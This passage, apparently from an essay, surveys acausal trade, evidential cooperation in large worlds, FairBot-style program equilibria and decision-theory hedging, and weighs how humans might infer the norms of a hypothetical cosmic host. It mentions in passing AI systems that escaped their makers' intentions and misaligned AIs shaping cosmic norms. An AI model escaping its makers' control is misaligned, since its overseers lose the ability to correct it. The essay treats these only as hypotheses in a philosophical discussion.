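Game theorists study a simpler version in which two players each submit a computer program to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. One early solution, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This avoids the regress but is fragile, because two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would defect against each other.

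Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, it looks as if each must wait for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they don't have to. It states that if arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument runs as follows:

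1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. These two steps follow from the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only truths. It can also cooperate with FairBots in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms.

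A related result, Payor's lemma, gives a shorter proof of cooperation. Each agent cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if P is provable, then P is true", where P again means that both cooperate. Suppose P is provable. Then the conditional is also provable, because any conditional follows from its second half. Both agents therefore cooperate, so P is true. This argument proves the conditional outright, so both agents can find the proof, and both cooperate.

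FairBot as described has unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real agent has. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. With a very low limit, they find no proof and both defect. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), nobody has yet worked out how high the limit must be, though a computer has checked proofs of this kind of cooperation.

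Levine also describes programs that usually simulate each other but sometimes cooperate without simulating. If the chance of this is 5 percent at each stage, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, and both programs cooperate. But such a program also cooperates 5 percent of the time with an opponent that always defects.

These results show that mutual prediction need not go on forever, but not that distant civilisations can trade. The programs can read each other's code, whereas civilisations that never exchange a signal would have to guess how the others decide. This difference also changes which decision theories support cooperation. A player who follows CDT has good reason to submit FairBot, because the other program will read it and respond. If nobody can read a civilisation's code, being a FairBot causes no response, so the civilisation needs a non-causal reason to be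 one.

### Whether humans can take part

Humans cannot predict a superintelligence in detail, let alone prove theorems about it. Levine points out that we can only partly read even one another's intentions, from cues like tone of voice and facial expression, and that we rely on contracts and audits to make promises credible. If acausal cooperation requires each side to understand the other, humans seem unable to take part.

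One reply is that a coarse model may be enough. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the agents cannot read each other's code and see only a single number that indicates how different they are. In one example, each owner chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both agents always cooperate, for a payoff of 3 each. Suppose one owner lowers the threshold to 0.5 in order to defect. That agent always defects, which adds 1 to the owner's payoff, but the gap is now 0.5, so the other agent cooperates only half the time, which is worth 1.5 on average. The owner's expected total falls from 3 to 2.5 because defecting makes the agents less alike and the other agent responds to that difference.

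The paper proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, such agents can reach every cooperative outcome that full transparency makes possible. In its experiments, however, neural networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect, and reached partial cooperation only after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves. The agents also need a reliable measure of how alike they are. The paper suggests that a mediator might provide one, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code. Humans have no comparable way to measure how similar they are to a cosmic host.

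When the host does the modelling, we need to know even less. In the worked case above, a human only has to believe that the host's model is right more than 55 percent of the time and know roughly what the host rewards, even if she cannot follow its reasoning.

But knowing so little is a danger, because the host has no reason to do anything in return if humans would comply whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot that cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates, since it loses nothing by doing so. A host that reasoned like PrudentBot would accept human compliance and give nothing back. To count as trading partners, humans would have to comply only if they had reason to think that hosts of this kind reciprocate, and be willing to stop if they found otherwise. That condition is simple enough for humans to apply,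 but applying it well requires evidence about hosts, which humans largely lack. If a superintelligence would understand the reasons for complying better than humans do, as Bostrom expects, the human contribution to acausal trade may consist mostly of deciding what kind of superintelligence to build.

### Uncertainty about decision theory

Most philosophers who have considered the question favour CDT over EDT, but few could reasonably be certain. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who is unsure should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. Suppose compliance is worth +50 according to EDT, because many similar agents elsewhere would probably comply too, and −1 according to CDT. If her credence is 0.2 in EDT and 0.8 in CDT, the expected value of complying is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2.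 With these values, she should comply as long as her credence in EDT is above about 2 percent.

This result depends on the size of that +50. In the earlier case of a single host with a 60 percent accurate model, EDT valued compliance at only +1. With that value, the same credences give 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so she should not comply.

MacAskill and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem about medicine to show how the stakes can grow. The first box holds one dose of a life-saving cure. The second holds ten doses if a 99 percent reliable predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. EDT favors taking only the second box, by 8.8 expected lives, and CDT favors taking both, by one life. If nobody else is involved, a player with only 1 percent credence in EDT should still take both. But many similar people might face the same problem, and her taking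 only the second box might be evidence that each of them is one percentage point more likely to do the same. With 1,025 such people, the stakes under EDT are high enough to change her decision. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because she has no causal influence on the others. The argument works only for an altruist, since a selfish player doesn't care whether distant strangers get the cure.

Two persuasive examples support hedging between decision theories. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a lifesaving cure, and the only benefit of taking both boxes is a stick of gum. Forgoing the gum seems sensible even to many people who lean towards CDT. In the other example, a $5 book from the year 10,000 conclusively proves which decision theory is correct. Paying $5 to make the right decision about lives seems obviously worthwhile. But if people ought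 simply to do what the correct theory recommends, whatever their doubts, then buying the book is a mistake, because under either theory it would be better to make the right choice at once and keep the $5.

Hedging between EDT and CDT requires comparing what is at stake under each. Such comparisons are hard between moral theories, which may value different things. MacAskill and colleagues argue that EDT and CDT can share a single measure of how good each outcome is, with a life saved counting the same under both, because the two theories disagree only about which probabilities to use.

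A critic may object that this common scale unfairly favours EDT, because correlated agents can multiply the stakes under EDT but never under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which correlation reduces the stakes under EDT. The player's evil twin faces the same choice with half as much money, and will give his winnings to a charity that undoes the good done by hers. His choice always matches hers, so the difference between her options under EDT falls from $9,600 to $4,800, while under CDT it remains $10,000. EDT therefore need not always win, but MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, so the critic is right that it will usually win for an altruist in a large universe.

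A causalist has better grounds for refusing the wager. She can hold My Favourite Theory, the view that people should act on the theory they find most likely, even when the stakes are higher under a theory they mostly reject. In her view, the +50 is only good news about other agents, and complying does not cause it. She can add that hedging leads to a regress. Someone unsure which decision theory is correct should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure how to settle that question, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and leave it unsolved. They defend only the conditional claim that if we ought to hedge, we should generally follow EDT.

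Refusing has a drawback, because the causalist must also take the gum and decline to buy the book. Dismissing EDT because it gives an absurd answer in some case is not enough either, since the wager works equally well with FDT in its place.

For an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues consider comparing infinite totals by adding up expected value over ever larger regions around the agent. With this method, the wager succeeds on any credence in EDT above zero, so even a person who was 99.9999 percent sure of CDT would have to act against CDT. They admit that the method conflicts with a very plausible principle, that one world is better than another if it contains the same people and some are better off and none worse off.

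## Calculating the return on cooperation

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means benefiting distant agents with other values because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do likewise. It doesn't require anyone to observe or model humans. If the idea is sound, humans could have a reason to respect the wishes of a host that knows nothing about them, and its strength would depend on how much they could expect in return. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) gave the first full account of the idea, under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality".

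### Why the size of the universe matters

Oesterheld starts from a game like Hofstadter's. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to every other player's payoff and adding $5 to their own. Everyone receives $38 if all give and $5 if all keep. Suppose one player's giving makes each of the other 19 more likely to give by *d*. If she gives, she should then expect an extra 38*d* dollars from the others, so EDT recommends giving when *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percent. Few strangers resemble each other that closely, and people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice. But with a million other players and the same payoffs, *d* only needs to exceed 0.00025 percent.

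A very large universe would contain far more than a million agents facing choices of this kind, and some of them would think about those choices as we do. They would also want different things, and most goals become harder to advance once the easy gains are gone. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Far away, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence of the other's, and both get far more than they give up.

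Oesterheld also works out an idealised case in which *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units for its own values, or *c* units for each of *k* other agents picked at random. If they all help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one of the *n* choices, so it expects *kc* units in total. Helping is better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. The agent's own values get no priority in this calculation, and it doesn't matter how many other agents refuse to cooperate.

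Real agents would not match perfectly, but Oesterheld thinks weak correlations are enough. If a billion agents are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate when we do, we should expect ten million more cooperators. This differs from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because if the agents decide mostly independently of one another, some of them will almost certainly cooperate too. It would be such a bet if there were a 1 percent chance that our choice was correlated with all billion choices and a 99 percent chance that it was correlated with none.

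Some agents might be *less* likely to cooperate if we do. Oesterheld doubts that there are many, since he sees little reason for evolution to produce minds that reason as we do and then do the opposite. Mathematics also limits how much agents can oppose one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Covariance measures how far two agents' choices move together. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, then among *n* agents, the sum of an agent's covariances with all the others can average as much as (*n* − 1)/4 but never less than −1/4.

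In ECL, an agent's choice is evidence about another's simply because the two reason alike, whereas acausal trade relies on each side predicting that the other will reciprocate. In the earlier example, the music lovers plant forests because they predict that forest lovers will compose music in return. Chi and Aldred (2024) write in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, that our decisions "influence" similar agents even if they never observe what we do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* adds that a party to acausal trade usually wants to learn a lot about the other party and verify that it is cooperating. In ECL there is nothing to verify, and learning about the other agents can do harm.

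The line between evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and acausal trade is less clear than it looks, because to know what my choice indicates about yours, I have to predict you while you are predicting me, as in acausal trade. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, concludes that there is no principled distinction between them, although he thinks humans might manage ECL and probably only superhuman AI could manage acausal trade.

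CDT gives no weight to correlation alone, but it can recommend that an agent commit to cooperating with copies of itself made later, because the commitment causes the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this supports a weaker form of ECL if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

### Treutlein's model

Oesterheld's idealised calculation gives every agent the same options. Treutlein, who drafted his paper in 2018 and revised it in 2023, allows agents to differ. An agent's *type* consists of its values and its circumstances, and *p*(*t′*|*t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent being of type *t′*. Let *u*(*t′*,*t*) be the value that an agent of type *t′* produces as judged by type *t*. If there are *n* agents, one of type *t* has an expected utility of

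*u*(*t*,*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × *u*(*t′*,*t*),

where the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The part before the plus sign is what the agent does for its own values at home, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else. The formula assumes that value in different places simply adds up. That suits someone who wants as much happiness as possible in total, but not someone who cares about the average.

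When there are many agents, the direct effect of an agent's own choice hardly matters. Treutlein gives an example with two equally common types. An agent who cooperates produces 2 units for each type, and one who defects produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all agents make the same choice. With only one other agent, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 in expectation and defecting is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18. The agent still gives up 1 unit of its own production for its type, but the expected return from the others is ten times as large.

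The sacrifice does not disappear altogether, because agents of the same type elsewhere make it too. With many agents, a compromise benefits type *t* if

Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × (gain to *t* when *t′* adopts it) ≥ *p*(*t*|*t*) × (loss to *t* when *t* adopts it),

where the sum now leaves out *t*. (Treutlein's opening summary prints the left side with its sign reversed, but a corollary later in the paper has the signs right.) An agent who is certain that everyone shares its values therefore has nothing to gain. The home term may also matter after all if there are nearly as many types as agents, since an agent could then expect only a handful of others of any given type, however large the universe.

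### How quickly the gains shrink

Suppose there are two types, and that spending an amount *y* on a goal yields √*y*, so each extra unit achieves less than the one before. Each agent has one unit to spend and assigns a probability *p* to any other agent being of the other type. If all agents give a share *x* to the other type's values, each type expects

(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*) + *p*√*x*

from an average agent elsewhere. The best value of *x* is *p*²/((1 − *p*)² + *p*²), which yields √((1 − *p*)² + *p*²). Without cooperation, agents of the other type contribute nothing, so the yield is only 1 − *p*.

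Treutlein compares this with logarithmic returns, where the first few units spent on a goal do most of the good. The table gives the results for both, with a budget of a billion units in the logarithmic case.

| Belief in the other type (*p*) | Share given, square-root returns | Gain | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
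| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly in proportion to *p*² as *p* gets smaller. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". If each type thinks the other is rare, it expects few gifts, and each gift is small because the giver also thinks its recipients are rare.

With logarithmic returns, a tenth of the budget achieves 89 percent of what the whole budget would, so agents can be generous without giving up much. Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a situation in which securing the gains from cooperation matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of them. The percentages depend on the size of the budget and on treating a single unit spent on a goal as worth nothing. With a budget of 100 units, the gain at *p* = 0.1 is only about 3 percent.

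In the model, the gain from cooperation also depends on how strongly we correlate with agents who have other values compared with those who share ours. Treutlein shows that doubting whether another type reasons as we do has the same effect as believing that the type is rarer. Suppose half of all agents have other values, but our choice is only a tenth as much evidence about them as about agents who share our values. The effective *p* is then 1/11, and the gain is about 0.5 percent with square-root returns or 8 percent with logarithmic ones. Adding more agents does not help, because it multiplies what our type gives up along with what the other type gives us. So not every positive correlation is enough, even in a very large universe, though Oesterheld's billion agents may give the impression that it is.

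The case for ECL is nearly the same whatever an agent's values are, and a decision theory such as EDT can guide an agent with any goal. This suggests that agents with different values should respond to the case in much the same way. But the agents most like us in temperament and upbringing, who are therefore most likely to find a strange argument persuasive when we do, may also be more likely to share our values.

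### Agreeing on a compromise

In the two-type example, symmetry makes the fair compromise obvious. Oesterheld gives a slightly more complex example in which it is not. Three players who think similarly own some cake, and each can send pieces to the others without communicating. The first has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. They would all be better off if the first ended up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But many other divisions would also make everyone better off, so a player who sends a slice of strawberry cannot tell how much vanilla to expect in return.

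Oesterheld and Treutlein both reduce the problem to choosing weights. If a compromise never ranks one prospect above another when everyone likes the second at least as much, it must amount to maximising some weighted sum of the players' utilities. Treutlein also proves that, given the additive values in his model, everyone who cooperates must use the same weights, or they will miss possible gains.

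Suppose music lovers and forest lovers each count their own goal twice as heavily as the other's. Music lovers would then refuse to give up 1 unit of value to create 1.9 units for forest lovers, and forest lovers would refuse the reverse. If both had accepted, each would have been 0.9 units better off. (Treutlein's proof requires smoothly varying options, and slightly different weights can be harmless where the options change abruptly.) Agents who use the same weights may still divide their resources unequally among the goals. In the two-type example with square-root returns, an agent who thinks the other type is rare gives it only a small share. This is because the other type equally thinks that givers like this one are rare, and so puts little expected value on their gifts.

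Adding up utilities would not determine the weights, because a utility scale is arbitrary. Scoring strawberry and vanilla as 400 and 100 instead of 4 and 1 would not change the strawberry lover's preferences, but it would give her a hundred times the influence. Oesterheld discusses rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard, such as equal variance across the possible outcomes.

Treutlein objects that maximising the rescaled sum can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit to provide 3 for another, who cannot help in return. Their utilities have the same variance, so maximising the rescaled sum requires the first player to make the sacrifice. A rational player with nothing to gain would stay out of the arrangement.

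Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. The product can be positive only if everyone gains, and changing the units of anyone's utility does not affect which outcome maximises it. In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob, who lives elsewhere, has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal adds the same amount of utility, while spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3.15 on hers, which raises their utilities to about 11.3 and 3.85.

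For ECL, the solution also has to be one that distant agents would pick without talking to us. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be such a Schelling point. It follows from a few plausible axioms, and also from a model in which players take turns making offers with a very small risk that talks break down. Economists on Earth found it fairly early, so others may have found it too. The main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could gain. Treutlein objects that it can treat two players who share a goal as if they were one. However, alien economists might not find the same axioms plausible, and the model does not include uncertainty about which solution others will choose.

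Even a good compromise is useless if each agent would do better by abandoning it. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium (not the same as the bargaining solution), no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In Treutlein's model, all agents in such an equilibrium pursue their own values and ignore everyone else's.

He therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a *dependency equilibrium*. This is a set of shared beliefs about what everyone will do, in which any action an agent might take has the highest expected utility *given that the agent takes it*. Suppose each agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma believes the other will match its choice. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

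Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies if the players' fallback is to pursue their own values, but so do many other compromises, and so does not compromising at all. The proof shows that cooperation would be rational for agents with suitable beliefs about one another, but it doesn't explain why agents who have never met would form those beliefs.

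### Whether the argument extends to a host

A cosmic host may consist of superintelligences, which would understand ECL far better than humans do. Oesterheld notes that acting for a particular reason gives no evidence about agents who do not share that reason, so someone who cooperates because of ECL learns nothing about how people who reject ECL will behave. A superintelligence might have good grounds for rejecting ECL, or might cooperate for reasons that no human has thought of.

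An exam analogy shows how much evidence a human's decision could still give about the host's. Suppose a professor always answers a yes-or-no question correctly, a student is right 60 percent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The chance that the professor answers yes is 60 percent if the student answers yes and 40 percent if the student answers no. The student's answer is therefore evidence about the professor's, but only because the student does better than chance. Humans may do little better than chance on whether distant minds should cooperate. They and the host may also be answering different questions, since cooperation could be right for the weak but wrong for the strong.

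Defenders of ECL can reply that agents in very different circumstances might still face the same abstract choice: whether to commit to benefiting everyone who makes a similar commitment. A superintelligence could carry out that commitment differently from a human. Its makers may also have faced our choice before they built it, and may have passed their decision on to it. Our choices would then be evidence about the host's makers, even if they were weak evidence about the host itself. This reply works better for civilisations that evolved as we did than for AI systems that escaped their makers' intentions, whose minds and circumstances probably resemble ours less. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a reading list on ECL that the centre has since extended, includes a 2023 essay by Lukas Finnveden on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs.

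Unequal power limits the return even where the correlation is strong. In Treutlein's example, Alice gains only if Bob spends more on her goal than she spends on his. So she will never give Bob more than he has, however rich she is. If she gave him as much as she could without losing out herself, his utility would rise by at most 41 percent. Humans would get far less from a deal like this than the 100 units of favour for 1 unit of compliance in the earlier examples of a host that rewards us.

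Humans might do better if they could provide, with little sacrifice, something that a host values and cannot get for itself. Their most valuable asset may be the part of the universe that their descendants, or a superintelligence they build, will one day control. Weak civilisations may also be so numerous that together they control a lot. In Treutlein's model, the relevant quantity is how much a whole type can contribute, so it is not an obstacle if a single member has few resources.

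Oesterheld argues that ECL does not even require reciprocity. We should help cooperators who can do nothing for us, because our choice may be evidence about others who can help us and whom we cannot help. A strong civilisation could therefore help weaker ones as evidence that still stronger ones will help it. But it might prefer the rule that the weak should help the strong. Oesterheld answers a similar trick with an example in which a player named Dennis decides that everyone should cooperate, except that people named Dennis may defect. By the same reasoning, another player, Dana, would make an exception for herself. This example does not show what would stop the strong from cooperating only with one another, since they are a larger group than people named Dennis and could all adopt the same self-serving rule.

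Learning what others will do can also remove the correlation between their choices and one's own, just as an EDT agent loses her reason to comply once she knows that she has the host's favour. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards in the donation game and reliably tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player's own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends defecting, as it would if she learned that most would cooperate. A superintelligence that could deduce what other civilisations do would be in a similar position unless it had committed itself beforehand or followed UDT, and humans can't know whether a host did either.

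Learning that it is strong weakens a civilisation's reason to cooperate less than learning what everyone else has chosen. Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes strong, regardless of its values, and that each strong civilisation can give up 5 units of what it wants to provide 1 unit of what they want to each of nine weak ones. For every strong civilisation with a given set of values, there are nine weak ones that share them. If all the strong civilisations give, each set of values loses 5 units and gains 9 for every strong civilisation that holds it. A strong civilisation that cares about its values everywhere therefore still has reason to give, as long as its choice is evidence about what other strong civilisations do.

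This reasoning no longer works if strength and values are correlated. If machines with one kind of goal always become strong, and creatures with another kind always stay weak, helping the weak would do nothing for the machines' goal. UDT would change this only if the machines, before learning their position, had given some real probability to some of the weak sharing their goal. The prospects for human values may therefore depend on whether any powerful civilisation shares them.

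ECL recommends serving a compromise among agents whose choices are correlated with ours, and those agents need not be the host. That compromise would give no weight to a powerful civilisation that reasons nothing like us, but it could give a lot to a large number of weak civilisations that reason as we do. ECL therefore supports following the host's norms only to the extent that they express this compromise. They might if the host's members arrived at them through reasoning we share, in which case humans could learn something about the norms by working out what the cooperating agents want.

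## Inferring what unseen agents want

Bostrom grants that if a cosmic host never contacts us, our own thinking about morality may be our only access to its moral views. Writers have still proposed at least five ways to narrow down what it might want, and a practical question helps to compare them. Suppose a spacecraft finds microbes in an ocean beneath the ice of a moon, and the next mission would carry a drill that engineers cannot fully sterilise. Would a cosmic host mind if we contaminated the moon?

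### Bostrom's direct guesses

In his 2022 draft, Bostrom makes four guesses about cosmic norms. We should not harm or disrespect local examples of things the host probably cares about. We should help others cooperate for mutual benefit, and help uphold the cosmic order. We should contribute to a common pool by securing resources now and later placing them under the control of cosmic norms. We should be modest, ready to learn, and not too insistent on getting our way.

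Bostrom does not derive these guesses, but they could come from considering what any community would want from a weak newcomer. If its members value some things, share others and keep some rules, the answer hardly depends on who they are, so we can give it without knowing anything about them. This generality also makes the answer less useful, because we cannot avoid harming what the host cares about until we know what that is. The guess about resources also depends on the host wanting newcomers to gather them, and a civilisation that values untouched places might want us to gather as few as possible.

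Bostrom suggests that even very abstract norms might have a short version that anyone could understand, such as "Loving kindness". One good reason to save a bumble bee that strays into the house, he says, is to cooperate with "the great unknown". He doesn't think this requires calculating the total value of the bees one could save and devoting oneself to the cause. Read this way, guesses about what the host wants describe an attitude, which is easier to adopt than a list of unknown preferences. But two kind and humble people could still disagree about what to do in a particular case.

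### The values of likely cooperators

Oesterheld's work on ECL requires a more specific estimate. We need to estimate only the values of agents whose choices are correlated with ours, and only their values about places far from them, since we can't affect anything near them. Oesterheld draws on what evolution tends to produce and what we know about human values. This gives rough frequencies of different values, which we would then have to combine into a compromise.

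Suffering is a good test case for inferring what unseen agents want. Bostrom compares the conscious self to a village elder, who stays in charge only while the rest of the tribe trusts him. The tribe uses pleasure and pain to put pressure on the elder, so a self that ignored them would not stay in charge for long. Selves of this kind are the main makers of human norms, which therefore tend to take account of suffering. If Bostrom is right, we should expect something similar on any planet where creatures learn through pleasure and pain and help make the rules. We have much less reason to expect it of a machine that learns in some other way. Bostrom adds that even a human society could develop norms that give suffering no weight.

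Human moral philosophies offer some evidence that reducing suffering is a widely shared aim. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 essay by Andrew Critch, recalls reading widely about moral philosophies and finding none that opposed reducing suffering, apart from exceptions such as retribution. Every other norm was either very specific or unwelcome to some of the philosophies. The commenter tentatively concluded that the most cooperative acts reduce suffering without sacrificing much else.

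However, all those philosophies come from one species. Suppose we start with no idea how common a value is among civilisations, and treat every frequency from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Finding the value in the only civilisation we know raises the probability of finding it in the next one from one half to two thirds. Even two thirds is too high, since we thought to check for this value only because we hold it.

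### What a society of civilisations would reward

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch advises against dwelling on a trade with one particular alien. Music lovers who plant forests please only forest lovers, but if they made something that almost every civilisation values, many civilisations would have reason to reward them. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a stylised example of how large the difference could be. Each person gets a utility of 1 from paying for something only they value, but 1,000 if they all agree to pay for something everyone values. This works only for people who have some goals in common, and Forethought leaves open whether people's values will converge completely, diverge completely or do neither.

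Critch expects civilisations to agree on norms as well as trades. They might refuse certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes. To find the norms, we would write down an argument about what beings who reflect on norms would support, and check that it still holds when those beings are considering the same argument. The check doesn't have to go on forever, for the same reason that two FairBots can prove that they will cooperate. Critch thinks that moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have long been doing roughly this.

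The norms he thinks most likely to pass concern boundaries. A boundary is anything that roughly separates the causes on either side of it, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Many kinds of minds would notice boundaries, so each could expect others to think about them, which it could not expect of a rule about following current fashions. On a cosmic scale, respecting boundaries would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth, and would require a civilisation that can never visit to get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

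Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asked why civilisations would settle on a collection of norms. Each might instead work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's into a single goal. Critch replied that merging would make a civilisation vulnerable, because another party could exaggerate its preferences to gain more weight. Civilisations would therefore need boundaries to decide whether to merge, and how far. Critch's argument seems right about the negotiation, but it doesn't show that boundaries would survive the merger. Dai also suspected that many of the parties would be AI systems that their makers had failed to align, which would make it even harder to guess what they would agree on.

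Critch argues that civilisations would probably all prefer norms that a newcomer can work out in the time available, because each of them has to learn the norms somehow. If so, any norms a host has are more likely to be ones we could find. This argument is weaker if the host's members learned its norms from one another by direct contact and do not care whether outsiders can follow them.

### The answer everyone would expect

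*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), a later essay by Critch, treats the search for norms as a guessing game. Two friends agree to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone network fails before they choose a place. Each will probably go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to. If ten strangers must find the same spot, the tower is an even safer guess, since the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice. People who feel more confident are also more willing to make the trip, which makes everyone else more confident.

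Critch replaces the meeting place with a moral question:

1. Take a question with two answers, such as whether stealing is good or bad, all else being equal.
2. Imagine a hugely varied population of successful civilisations, with no shared history.
3. Suppose they are all trying to give the most common answer, and all know this about one another.
4. Look for a simple reason that favours one answer and that almost any of them would notice.

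Critch argues that members of a civilisation that openly approved of stealing would have to devote a great deal of effort to guarding their possessions and could hardly make long-term plans. A civilisation could avoid this problem only under special assumptions. Civilisations that noticed this would expect others to notice it too, so "bad" is the natural judgement of stealing. The norm against stealing also works at every scale, among the parts of a cell, among people and among whole civilisations, and groups that keep it can combine into larger groups. Critch reaches similar verdicts against lying and killing and in favour of healing and mutually beneficial trade.

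The essay does not claim that every civilisation agrees with these verdicts, or even that most obey them. Suppose 1 percent of civilisations follow a norm and benefit slightly, 99 percent have no view, and almost none follow the opposite norm. Critch thinks the norm could still be the expected answer if its advantages were easy to see. This makes the expected answer easier to find but less informative about a host, whose members might not back a norm that 99 percent of civilisations have no view on.

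Simple reasons can also mislead. Critch imagines that 10 percent of the population would answer "good" for a simple reason, 20 percent would answer "bad" for another simple reason, and 70 percent would answer "good" for a reason too difficult for us. Counting only the reasons we can understand, we would see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", although 80 percent of the population favoured "good". Difficult reasons might be especially likely to determine the majority view in a host of superintelligences.

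The expected answer depends on who is playing. One reader of the essay, a long-time Parisian, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, and found that Google's Gemini model suggested the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. To allow for this, Critch proposes asking the members of the imagined population what population they would imagine, averaging their answers, and repeating. Another reader worried that the procedure would end with minds that imagine only minds like themselves. Suppose half the population is open-minded and the other half closed-minded, and that open-minded members give equal weight to both kinds while closed-minded members give weight only to their own. Because closed-minded members give the open-minded no weight, the open-minded share halves each round, falling to a quarter after one round and about 0.05 percent after ten.

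Civilisations may not even find the same questions natural. Dai pointed out that he regularly shuts down AI coding agents that have gone off course and reclaims their resources. In a civilisation of countless agents under one superintelligence, this might be so routine that nobody would have a concept of stealing. Another reader suggested splitting the question about stealing in two, since some civilisations would condemn stealing from their own members and approve of stealing from outsiders. Critch answered that taking from outsiders is the same act one level up, where groups are members of a larger system that could thrive on trade or perish from conflict. That answer is persuasive for neighbours, but civilisations that never meet may have no larger system to protect.

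### A minimal set of norms

The March 2026 essay that reconstructed Bostrom's premises as a ladder takes a more selective approach. It considers only agents that reflect on their goals, are disposed to cooperate and care about what happens across the cosmos. It then looks for principles that such agents would have practical reasons to adopt whatever they are made of, and arrives at five:

- **Accurate beliefs.** Keep a picture of the world that new evidence can change, and avoid self-deception.
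- **Impartiality.** Give some weight to every being whose welfare matters, and more weight when more is at stake.
- **Priority to extreme suffering.** Count a reduction in severe suffering for more than a gain in mild pleasure.
- **Cooperation.** Seek compromises that leave nobody worse off, to the degree that one's choices are connected with those of others.
- **Caution.** Prefer reversible options, and avoid locking in one outcome or destroying value for good.

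The practical reasons are stronger for some of these principles than for others. Nearly any agent does better with accurate beliefs. Impartiality benefits an agent only if someone rewards it or if the agent already cares about others, and a powerful civilisation might gain more by favouring itself. The essay accepts that giving priority to suffering is controversial and lets those who reject this principle leave it out. A rational civilisation would also violate the principle of caution in some cases. Anders Sandberg has pointed out that one side in a conflict over territory may do best to destroy resources its rival would otherwise capture.

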